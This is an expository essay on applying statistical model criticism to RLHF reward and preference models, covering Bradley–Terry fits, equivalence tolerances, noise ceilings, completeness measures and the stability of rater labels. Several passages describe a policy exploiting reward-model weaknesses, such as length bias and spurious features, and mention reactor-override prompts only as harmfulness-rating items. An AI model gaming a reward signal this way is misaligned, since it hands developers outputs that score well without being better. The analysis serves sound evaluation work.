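# Checking reward and preference models with the methods of statistical model criticism

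## What a preference model asserts and what it means to check it

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two responses a person would choose. AI developers fit such models to records of human choices, mostly between two answers that language models have written to the same question. A reward model is a preference model that gives each response a single score. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs, in a group of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes these methods as one part of the longer training that now follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

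A reward model is a fitted statistical model, closely related to logistic regression, and statisticians have spent decades developing ways to find out what fitted models get wrong. They call this model criticism, which means looking for ways a fitted model disagrees with data, as distinct from fitting it or ranking it against other models. Criticising a reward model requires knowing what it asserts, and explaining that requires describing how developers build and use one.

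### From comparisons to a trained system

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually one trained to imitate answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the longer answer. A reward model learns from the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, and none of these shows whether the rater cared about the name or liked the caveat.

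The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. The developer removes the final layer, which predicts the next word, and puts in its place a small layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(y1 over y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

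The difference between the two scores is the score margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability that people choose the first response, and a margin of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 70%. The margin equals the log-odds of that choice, so 0.85 corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1. The prediction depends only on the margin, so scores of 2.10 and 1.25 give the same prediction as scores of 102.10 and 101.25, and a score on its own carries no information about how good a response is.

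To fit the model, the developer adjusts its parameters until the average of the following loss over all comparisons is as small as possible:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The pair with the margin of 0.85 adds 0.36 to the total if the rater chose the response with the higher score, and 1.21 if the rater chose the other one. Minimizing the total is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model of yes-or-no outcomes. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, this reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

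Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n, they draw n responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to train the language model, which researchers call the policy and treat as a distribution over responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting distribution. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

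### Three claims behind one score

Anyone who fits a reward model this way and then optimises against it relies on three separate claims, about the labels, the model's structure and the use of the scores.

A preference model treats each label as an independent draw with the stated probability. At a margin of 0.85, the rater's choice should behave like the toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Ordinary data collection easily violates this independence. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert reports that the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled such pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, so they grouped and weighted the pairs by prompt. The dependence is visible without fitting a model, because a ranking can never contain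 a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while three independent tosses of a fair coin would produce a cycle one time in four. Labels also tend to lose information, since many raters mark how strongly they prefer a response but most developers record only "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team added a term to the loss to account for the strength of preference, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

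The structural claim is that one number per response is enough, that a logistic curve connects margins to choices, and that the raters form a single population. Suppose half the raters choose the first response 95% of the time and the other half choose it 45% of the time. Pooled, they choose it 70% of the time, and the fitted margin is 0.85, the same as if every rater chose it 70% of the time. Ignoring this split does no harm when predicting the next label from a random rater, but it matters a good deal to a developer who wants to know whether the first response is better. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix this. Separate methods can test whether a single score can represent people's choices at all.

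The strongest claim, the one about use, is that a higher score means a better output, even for outputs unlike any a rater has seen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple account of how this can fail. The score mixes real acceptability with a spurious feature, which raters happened to favour but which does not make an output acceptable in deployment. Under the penalised objective above, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/τ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the spurious feature adds 0.5 to a score. This moves a prediction in the comparison data from 50% to 62%, which is easy to overlook, but it multiplies the odds of the response by e^5, about 148, in a policy trained with τ = 0.1. The paper includes a two-outcome example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though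 the reward looked predictive in training.

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) classifies failures in nearly the same way, as ambiguous preferences, model misspecification and reward misgeneralisation. It seems right to keep the claims separate, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A reward model may predict new labels very well and still give misleading scores once the policy produces outputs that no rater compared.

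### Which models can be checked directly

Checking a preference model requires probabilities to compare with labels, and these are easier to get from some models than from others. For a scalar reward model, the probability that one response is preferred to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. People often normalise scores before training a policy, and the difference between rescaled scores is no longer a log-odds, so the check should use the scores from before normalisation.

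Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward. A response's score is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The developer sets the constant β. The prompt term cancels in the margin between two responses to the same prompt. If training raised the log-probability of one response by 6.0 and lowered that of the other by 2.5, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85, and the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is again 70%. The checker needs β and the log-probabilities under both policies, so this calculation isn't possible for systems that return only text.

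Language-model judges take more work to check. The judge is given a question, two answers and instructions for judging, and it returns a verdict of A, B or, in many set-ups, a tie, rather than a probability. Lambert notes that users commonly set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 to make the ratings less variable. At that setting the judge returns much the same verdict each time, so the implied probability is 0 or 1. To get a frequency, the checker has to raise the temperature, run the judge repeatedly with the answers in both orders, and count the verdicts. If fourteen of twenty verdicts favor the first answer, the frequency is 70%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, so twenty runs give only a rough estimate for any one pair. The frequency also changes with the temperature, so the temperature has to be treated as part of the model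 being tested. The frequency measures how much the judge's verdicts vary, which need not resemble how much people disagree.

Some reward models do not predict preferences. An outcome reward model, for example, predicts whether a solution will reach a correct answer, and its predictions can be compared with correctness labels.

### Estimation and criticism

In 1976 the statistician George Box described science as a back-and-forth between theory and data, and a few years later he argued that it needs two kinds of inference. Estimation works out the parameters on the assumption that the model is right. Criticism, a name Box credited to Cuthbert Daniel, asks whether the data make the model believable in the first place. Box gave the idea a mathematical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Write θ for the parameters and y for the data. A full Bayesian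 model, prior included, is a joint distribution of the two, and it splits into a product:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y)

Estimation uses the factor p(θ | y), the posterior, which describes what the data imply about the parameters if the model is true. Model criticism uses the factor p(y), the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible data set before anyone collects one.

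*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) illustrates the difference with an example. An investigator about to run ten trials believes that the success rate is near 0.2, with as much confidence as twenty earlier trials would give. Under the predictive distribution, three successes have a probability of 0.17 and would be unsurprising, while eight or more have a probability of about 0.001. If eight successes do occur, estimation still returns a success rate of 0.40, give or take 0.09. That estimate looks reasonable, and nothing in it shows that the data were nearly impossible under the assumptions that produced it. In Box's words, the posterior "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model".

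Developers of reward models seldom compute posteriors, but the point carries over. Minimising the loss returns a set of scores whatever process generated the labels. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) take the view that the model is always false, and that fitting moves towards the closest available approximation to the process that generated the data, with closeness measured by likelihood. That approximation may not be close in the respects the user cares about, so a separate check is needed.

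*Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) shows this activity most clearly. An investigator alternates between two roles, the model's sponsor and its critic. As critic, the investigator could compute one overall probability for the whole data set, but a bad result would not show what was wrong. Bailey and Box think it more useful to check particular assumptions one at a time, each with a quantity that is sensitive to it. This is now called a test quantity, a number computed from data and chosen because it would differ if the model were wrong in a particular way. They try this on an example from a statistics textbook but can only partly carry it out, because the textbook prints the mean and variance of ten observations but not the observations themselves. Anyone who receives a reward model with only a single accuracy figure is limited in much the same way.

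Gelman and Shalizi state the same aim more bluntly. They already know that their models are false, so they consider a test that merely confirms it a waste of effort. They want "to learn how, in particular, this model fails". In one study, they modelled American voting with a regression that let states differ in how Republican they were but gave income the same effect in every state. Plots of the data against the fitted curves showed them that the model did not fit, before they had a rival model to compare it with. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed far more in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They add that passing a check supports a model only to the extent that the check would probably have failed if the flaw had been present.

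Statisticians in this tradition disagree about how to check a model. Box held that criticism needs significance tests for its formal justification, since people can see patterns in almost anything. Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs and data simulated from the fitted model, and they acknowledge a dispute over whether such checks detect enough. Some Bayesians object more fundamentally that there is no role for testing a model alone, and that if other models are plausible, one should add them to the list and compute which is most probable. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can write down every model that might be right. Their answer is persuasive for reward models, because a comparison finds only the best of the candidates, and all of them may share a fault, especially if they share training data.

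### Two models with the same accuracy

Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which are labelled comparisons not used to fit or select the model. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Consider two hypothetical models and 1,000 held-out pairs, one per prompt. In half of the pairs the two responses have similar lengths, and in the other half one is much longer. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model gives every pair a margin of the same size.

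| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 1,000 pairs | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, similar lengths | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy, very different lengths | 70% | 50% |
| Size of every margin | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| Probability given to the higher-scored response | 95% | 70% |
| Average loss | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but B has a much lower average loss, and A's loss is worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Model criticism shows that A is overconfident by 25 percentage points everywhere. Dividing its scores by about 3.5 fixes this, and best-of-n doesn't even need the fix, because rescaling leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Model B predicts 70% on average and is right 70% of the time. But suppose it scores the longer response higher whenever the lengths differ a lot, while people chose the longer one only half the time in those pairs. A policy trained on B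 would then learn to write longer responses that raters like no better. This fault is more dangerous than A's, and neither accuracy nor average loss reveals it.

Research on trained systems also suggests that accuracy is not enough on its own. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that accuracy depends only on how a model ranks responses, not on how far apart their scores are. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than a much less accurate one if the accurate model's scores barely separate the responses the policy is likely to produce. Their experiments on models of up to eight billion parameters agree with the theory. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with the quality of the language models that training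 produced, and attributes this to prompts that differ from those used in training. Accuracy still has value, but these results suggest that it is mostly evidence of how well a model ranks the responses in the test set, and much weaker evidence for the claim about use.

With enough data, model criticism always finds some misfit. In *Comment*, Gelman (2007) describes a model of elections in which 12.6% of the real contests had switched parties, while 95% of the simulated data sets had between 13.0% and 14.3%. The model was off by about one percentage point, which Gelman judged to be of no practical significance. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests whether perturbing the inputs lowers a reward model's confidence in its choices, reports the size of the change as well as the p-value. Which sizes matter depends on what the scores are for, and it is better to decide that before seeing any results.

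## Setting in advance how good is good enough

Whether a preference model appears to fit depends mostly on how many comparisons are used to check it. In a group of pairs to which the model gives an average probability near 50%, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the observed frequency over n independent pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√n. With a million comparisons, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points, so a misfit of 0.2 points is four standard errors from zero and any conventional test rejects the model. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a misfit of 7 points is only about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline.

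In 1938, the statistician Joseph Berkson expected that a test on some 200,000 real observations would reject the normal curve whatever the observations were, and he asked what use a test is if its result is known beforehand. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, illustrate the problem using the blood pressures of 1,239 women. A plot of the data follows the normal curve closely except at the extremes, yet a standard test rejects normality with a p-value of 0.0016. When they drew smaller samples from the same data, the test rejected normality in about half of the samples of 315 women and in 13% of the samples of 100.

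They propose reporting that 315 as the model credibility index, which is the sample size at which a test would reject the model half the time. For the preference model above, the index is roughly (0.98/misfit)², which gives 196 pairs for a misfit of 7 points and 240,000 for one of 0.2 points. The index describes the model better than a p-value does, but it is awkward to use. It depends on the test, and two other tests on the same blood pressures gave 220 and 240. *The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) points out that grouping the data often raises the index without improving the model, because grouped data carry less information. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) notes that an index estimated by subsampling can never exceed the size of the original sample.

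### Testing against a tolerance

A simpler approach is to decide how much misfit the intended use can tolerate and then check whether the misfit is smaller than that. Lindsay and Liu trace the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 separated statistical from practical significance by testing whether the truth lay within a zone around the model. In what statisticians now call an equivalence test, the checker fixes a tolerance, computes an interval for the misfit, and passes the model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. Checkers usually use a 90% interval because it is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each edge of the tolerance. The table applies a tolerance of ±3 points to four hypothetical results.

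| Pairs | Observed misfit (points) | z | 90% interval | Test for any misfit | Tolerance of ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.6 | −3.8 to 7.8 | passes | undecided |
| 200 | 7 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 12.8 | fails | undecided |
| 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 4.2 to 5.8 | fails | fails |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.12 to 0.28 | fails | passes |

Under this rule, a small sample can no longer help a model pass. Even a model with no misfit needs about 2,400 independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing at ±3 points, and about 21,000 at ±1 point. Each subgroup the checker cares about needs that many pairs too. Model B in the previous section had no misfit on average but was off by 20 points in each half of the data, so it would have passed if the tolerance applied only to the average.

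*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used such a tolerance on models of choice, though not on reward models. People and language models played a repeated game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk. The researchers fitted several models of strategy to the choices, simulated new games from the best-fitting model for each group, and compared three quantities with the real games. They accepted the fit on a quantity if more than 97.5% of the distribution of the discrepancy between simulated and real games lay within ±0.05. The human players switched between working and shirking on 45.5% of trials, and the model fitted to them switched on 47.9%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 49%. A check for any misfit would have rejected that model because the interval excludes the human rate, but the tolerance accepted it. For one version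 of DeepSeek, even the best-fitting of the candidate models worked on 66% of simulated trials, while DeepSeek had worked on 1.4% of real ones.

The study also shows a weakness of using the same band for every measure. GPT-4.1 switched in 4.4% of trials and its model in 9.1%. The gap of 4.7 points is inside the band, even though the model switched about twice as often as GPT-4.1. The model failed only because too much of the distribution around that gap fell outside the band. Rare events need a much narrower tolerance, or one expressed as a ratio.

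### What a passed check is worth

A large p-value from a test of fit means only that the test did not find a misfit, but people typically read it as showing that the model fits. For example, *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry*, a tutorial, reports a p-value of 0.210 from a common test for logistic models and concludes that the model fits well. It also repeats a warning from the statisticians who developed the test that no such test is very accurate with 100 observations, and their advice to use 500.

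The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on the principle that passing a check counts only to the extent that a flaw would probably have caused a failure. Gelman and Shalizi share this principle, which Mayo (2025) calls the severity requirement in *Severe Testing*. Severity is a probability that one can calculate after seeing the result. In Mayo's example, a mean water temperature is estimated at 152 degrees with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84, because a true mean of 151 would have given an estimate below 152 84% of the time. The claim that it exceeds 153 has a severity of 0.16 and is unwarranted, even though the test rejected the hypothesis that the mean is 150 or less.

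The same calculation works for a model that has passed. In the first row of the table, the estimated misfit from 200 pairs was 2 points. If the true misfit were 3 points, an estimate above 2 would occur 61% of the time, so the claim that the misfit is below 3 has a severity of only 0.61. The claim that it is below 5 has a severity of 0.80, which would rise above 0.99 if the same estimate came from 2,000 pairs. An equivalence test at the usual level requires a severity of at least 0.95 at both edges of the tolerance.

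Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, objects that severity does not converge as samples grow. If the true misfit equals the tolerance exactly, the severity of the claim that it is smaller is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. A threshold of 0.95 therefore accepts this false claim 5% of the time. Glymour correctly concludes that the threshold must rise with the sample size, but for a checker with a fixed tolerance, the problem arises only when the misfit equals the tolerance. When the misfit is clearly larger, the chance of wrongly accepting the claim approaches zero as the sample grows.

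Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers criticize severity on different grounds. They object that it ignores what counts as the normal state of affairs and gives no credit to specific, risky hypotheses. They instead measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, and many Bayesians hold that once the data are in, the way someone ran the test no longer matters. Mayo replies that the reference value is part of the test, that riskiness belongs to a hypothesis in relation to a test, and that a hypothesis can easily beat one rival while both are badly wrong. For model checking, Mayo seems right that the way a test is run matters. If a developer tries twenty test quantities and reports the five that came out well, or sets the tolerance after seeing the misfit, the model could hardly have failed the check, but the likelihoods of the reported data don't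 show this.

### The best accuracy anyone could reach

A tolerance for accuracy should be measured from the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach, rather than from 100%. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so even a perfect model of their choices mispredicts some labels. Evaluators usually estimate the ceiling from how often two raters agree, but the agreement rate does not determine it.

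Suppose that two raters, drawn at random, agree on 75% of pairs. For any one pair, let p be the share of raters who choose the more popular response, so that p is at least one half. The best a model can do is predict the popular response, and it will match a random rater with probability p. Two independent raters agree when both choose the popular response or both choose the other one:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

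Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If every pair is equally contentious, agreement is 0.75 on each, and the best possible accuracy is p = (1 + √0.5)/2 = 85.4%. If raters are instead unanimous on half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, average agreement is still (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, but the best possible accuracy falls to (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75%. Every other way of spreading the disagreement gives a result between these two, because the curve of p against agreement bends downwards. Averaging over unequal pairs can only lower the result from 85.4%, and it can't go below the straight line that joins the curve's endpoints, on which accuracy equals agreement. A model that scores 74% may therefore be anywhere from one to eleven points below the best possible accuracy.

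Researchers often assume one of these extremes without saying so. In *TripScore* (2025), which scores travel plans, raters agree 71.7% of the time over three options. The paper assumes evenly spread noise, which gives a typical rater an accuracy of 83.9% against the underlying truth. It does test this assumption. If noise is evenly spread, all three raters should agree on about 59% of the items, and they agreed on 59.0%. With only two options, this test can't distinguish the two extreme cases above, because three raters would all agree on 62.5% of pairs in both. Distinguishing them takes four raters per pair, who would all agree on 53% of pairs if disagreement is even and 56% if it is concentrated.

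The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right answer. If the labels are the majority votes of five raters, the range in the example becomes 75% to 97.5%. Comparing a single rater with a majority that includes the rater's own vote inflates the measured agreement. Five people tossing coins, for example, would each match their majority 69% of the time. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) handles this by reporting an upper bound that includes the participant's own judgements in the average and a lower bound that leaves them out.

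The ceiling that human agreement sets on accuracy can also fall as the outputs improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that individual listeners agreed with a clear majority 88.7% of the time on a dataset of synthetic speech full of audible faults, but 76.4% of the time on recent commercial systems. When the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair were split at random into two groups, the two majorities agreed on 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. A preference model's accuracy may therefore drop on a newer dataset even if the model is no worse than before.

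It seems best to report a range. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sets a rule in advance that a classifier can be said to reach a given percentage of its ceiling only if the claim holds at the conservative ends of the estimates. Otherwise, the paper reports an interval.

### How much of the predictable part the model captures

With a ceiling in hand, one can place a model on a scale between guessing and the best possible prediction. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call the position on this scale completeness:

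completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error)

For a preference model, the naive rule is a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time. If the model's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, completeness is (70 − 50)/(80 − 50), or two thirds. Completeness is uncertain when the ceiling is. With the range derived above, the same model is 80% complete if the ceiling is 75%, but 56% complete if the ceiling is 85.4%.

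When economists introduced this measure, they found that prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, while the best model they used of how people try to imitate random sequences was 24% complete. They estimated the lowest possible error by using the average answer to each question as the prediction, which requires many answers per question. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a checker has to pay for repeated ratings on at least a sample. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did this for graphic design by having five professional designers rank each set of images. They put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%, and a small model trained on the data reached 61.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model is only about 46% complete.

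A model's completeness depends on what information it receives and how error is measured. In the previous section's example, two groups of raters chose a response 95% and 45% of the time. A model that doesn't know who is rating can be right at most 70% of the time, while one that does know can reach 75%, so a model without that information could be fully complete and still miss something learnable. If the ceiling is 80% on every pair, models A and B from that section are both two thirds complete in accuracy. Measured by average loss, however, B is 43% complete and A is at minus 133%, because its loss is worse than that of a coin toss.

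High completeness is less impressive in a model that would have fitted any data. To measure this flexibility, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated 100 random sets of valuations for gambles, constrained only by a few basic rules such as preferring more money to less, and fitted prospect theory to each one. Its completeness averaged 71% on the random sets, against 95% on real data. Its restrictiveness, the average share of the naive rule's error that remains after fitting to the random sets, was therefore 0.29. A version with one parameter fewer was 91% complete on the real data and had a restrictiveness of 0.49, and they judge that this version keeps most of the theory's useful content.

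Large neural networks are among the most flexible models. Testing them on held-out pairs protects against memorised labels, but Fudenberg and colleagues note that such testing tends to favour ever more flexible models as data grow. To apply their idea to a reward model, one could invent raters with arbitrary tastes, label the existing pairs according to those tastes, train the same network on the labels and compute its completeness on held-out pairs. If the network learned every invented taste as well as the real one, its success with real raters would be evidence that their choices can be learned from the training data, but little evidence that it has a built-in tendency to predict human preferences correctly where data are missing.

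A developer who downloads a finished reward model is using one that nobody fitted to that developer's raters. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, extends both measures to such cases by taking a theory's parameters from earlier literature instead of fitting them. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility theory 85%, and disappointment aversion 3%. A good fit to the data used for fitting is therefore no guide to how much of that fit will remain on other data.

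### Adequate for which purpose

Whether two-thirds completeness is enough, or a misfit of 3 points too much, depends on the model's job. Hodges and Lehmann gave no detailed advice on how large to make their zone, and no statistical argument can supply it. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, calls a model adequate for a purpose in a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the people who use the model, their method and the circumstances, so adequacy depends on these as well as on the model. A reward model might be adequate for picking the best of four responses but inadequate for long training, even though its scores are the same in both cases.

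Parker distinguishes direct tests of a model, which sample from its intended type of use, from indirect tests, which examine its performance elsewhere. For example, scientists don't want to wait for a reactor breach to test a model of how radioactive material spreads, so they test it on other materials in other places. These tests provide weak support if the terrain there is simpler than around the reactor. Accuracy on a public benchmark is likewise an indirect test of a reward model.

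One objection to this view is that evaluators often can't establish that a model is adequate for what they care about. In that case, Parker recommends settling for a less demanding purpose that is still useful. Climate models, for instance, may be adequate for showing what could happen but not for making predictions within fixed margins. Another objection is that the view can blame a good model for problems caused by a bad method. Parker accepts that an accurate model can be inadequate for some users, but replies that users need to know whether the model will work with the methods they actually have. This seems right for reward models too, where the remedy may be a stronger penalty in training rather than a better reward model.

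Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool of evaluation when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. Wallis is writing about models of data, but the same objection could be raised against publicly released reward models, because their makers don't know what others will do with them. The makers can at least publish misfits by subgroup, with their intervals, and let users set the tolerance. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that judging by purpose is how practical and ethical goals properly enter scientific assessment. Such goals, as well as statistics, are needed to decide how many harmful answers are too many.

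### Four uses and their tolerances

A judge's bias matters least when the judge is used to rank AI systems. If it overrates every system by 5 points, the differences between systems are unaffected. The tolerance therefore applies to how much the bias varies between systems, and it has to be smaller than the smallest gap one wants to detect. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) used an automatic judge that scored images 0.067 below the average human, and argues that this bias cancels because it is common to all eight variants being compared. Its evidence is a test that found no significant difference in bias between variants (p = 0.95), with 21 human-labelled images per variant. But the estimated biases differed by as much as 0.084, more than the average bias. An equivalence test would have shown which gaps between variants are large enough to trust.

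A developer who uses a reward model to filter data needs to set a tolerance for the share of bad responses in the filtered data. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 responses are bad, and a filter keeps 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It keeps 8,100 good and 200 bad responses, so 2.4% of the filtered data are bad. If 30% of the original responses were bad, 8.7% of the filtered data would be. A developer who tolerates at most 3% should accept the filter for the first source and reject it for the second, even though the reward model is the same. Scoring errors affect the filtered data only when they move a response across the cut-off, so calibration matters only near it.

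Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, so a rare scoring error can determine the outcome. If the reward model scores responses with a particular fault above all others, the fault must occur in no more than about 0.01% of responses to be kept out of 99% of selections from 100 responses. A high average accuracy doesn't show that the model meets this requirement.

For reinforcement learning, a developer can derive the tolerance from the penalty τ. The previous section showed that an error in the score multiplies a response's odds by exp(error/τ) in the best policy. If the developer will accept at most a doubling of the odds, then with τ = 0.1 the error must stay below 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07. An error of that size moves a predicted preference from 50% to 51.7%. Checking that the error is within ±1.7 points takes about 7,100 independent pairs for every feature the developer is worried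 about, and the pairs would have to resemble what the policy will write after training. Few developers are likely to have such data, which is a reason to use a larger τ or to stop training early.

### Faults too rare to have been seen

To conclude with 95% confidence that a fault is rarer than 0.01%, the tolerance for best-of-n, someone must inspect about 30,000 responses and find no instance of it. If a fault has frequency f, the chance of seeing none in m independent responses is (1 − f)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is about 3/f, because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f for small f. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a fault of frequency 1%, about 300 responses are enough.

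The rule also gives an upper limit on how often a fault occurs when an inspection finds none. A team that has read 500 responses without finding the fault can claim, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than 3/500 of responses, or 0.6%. At that frequency, about 45% of the batches in best-of-100 would contain it. If the team finds one fault in n responses, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

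The rule assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, they need twice as many responses, and they may notice fewer than half of the faults that persuade people, such as confident false citations. The rule also assumes that the responses are drawn independently from the distribution the developer will use. If the fault depends on the prompt, 30,000 responses to 300 prompts contain much less information than 30,000 responses to different prompts. Finding no faults in a sample from the starting policy also doesn't guarantee that faults will be rare in the policy that training produces.

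## Checking the labels before the model

The tolerances and ceilings in the previous section compare a model with labels, as do most of the checks that follow. A label records only that a person picked one response, or gave it a score, on one occasion. Developers want to infer more from it, such as which response people prefer or which one is better. That inference is sound only if raters have a preference to report, would report much the same one if asked again, and are not all mistaken in the same way. The noise ceiling allows for disagreement among raters but doesn't show what causes it.

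### Whether an answer is a preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave weakly related answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the data behind RLHF often have the same problem. They place responses on a range. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers from people who have no preference. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a change of wording can change the answer. Genuine preferences, at the other end, hold steady over time and across equivalent wordings. A further category, measurement artefacts, covers answers from raters who misread the response or misunderstood the task.

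To find out where a response falls, they propose asking the same rater the same question under different conditions. The temporal check repeats an item later, the framing check rewords it, and the order check shows the same two responses in reverse order. Each check measures the share of items on which the two answers match or, on a 100-point scale, come within about 15 points of each other. They take instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order as a sign that raters are doing just enough to get through the task.

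Their two main analyses use the first two checks, but the order check matters a good deal for pairwise data. Suppose raters who have no other reason to prefer either response choose the first one they see 58% of the time. If the interface shuffles the order, this habit cancels out and each response wins half the time. If a newer system's responses always appear first, the reward model learns a margin of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, in favour of the newer system.

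For the temporal check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, in which participants score responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified the cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

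The 57% share of non-attitudes covers only cases selected for being inconsistent, so, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The researchers also used their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and thanks as non-attitudes. Some of the swings may have another explanation. PRISM shows participants several models' replies side by side at the start of a conversation, and an ordinary greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one.

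For the framing check, they took three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points, and in another 12.5% they differed by 16 to 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, though, people scored the first request 15 points higher, so many may have seen a real difference between the two. If they did, the pair is a poor test of sensitivity to wording. In four other pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, and people reversed the expected order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

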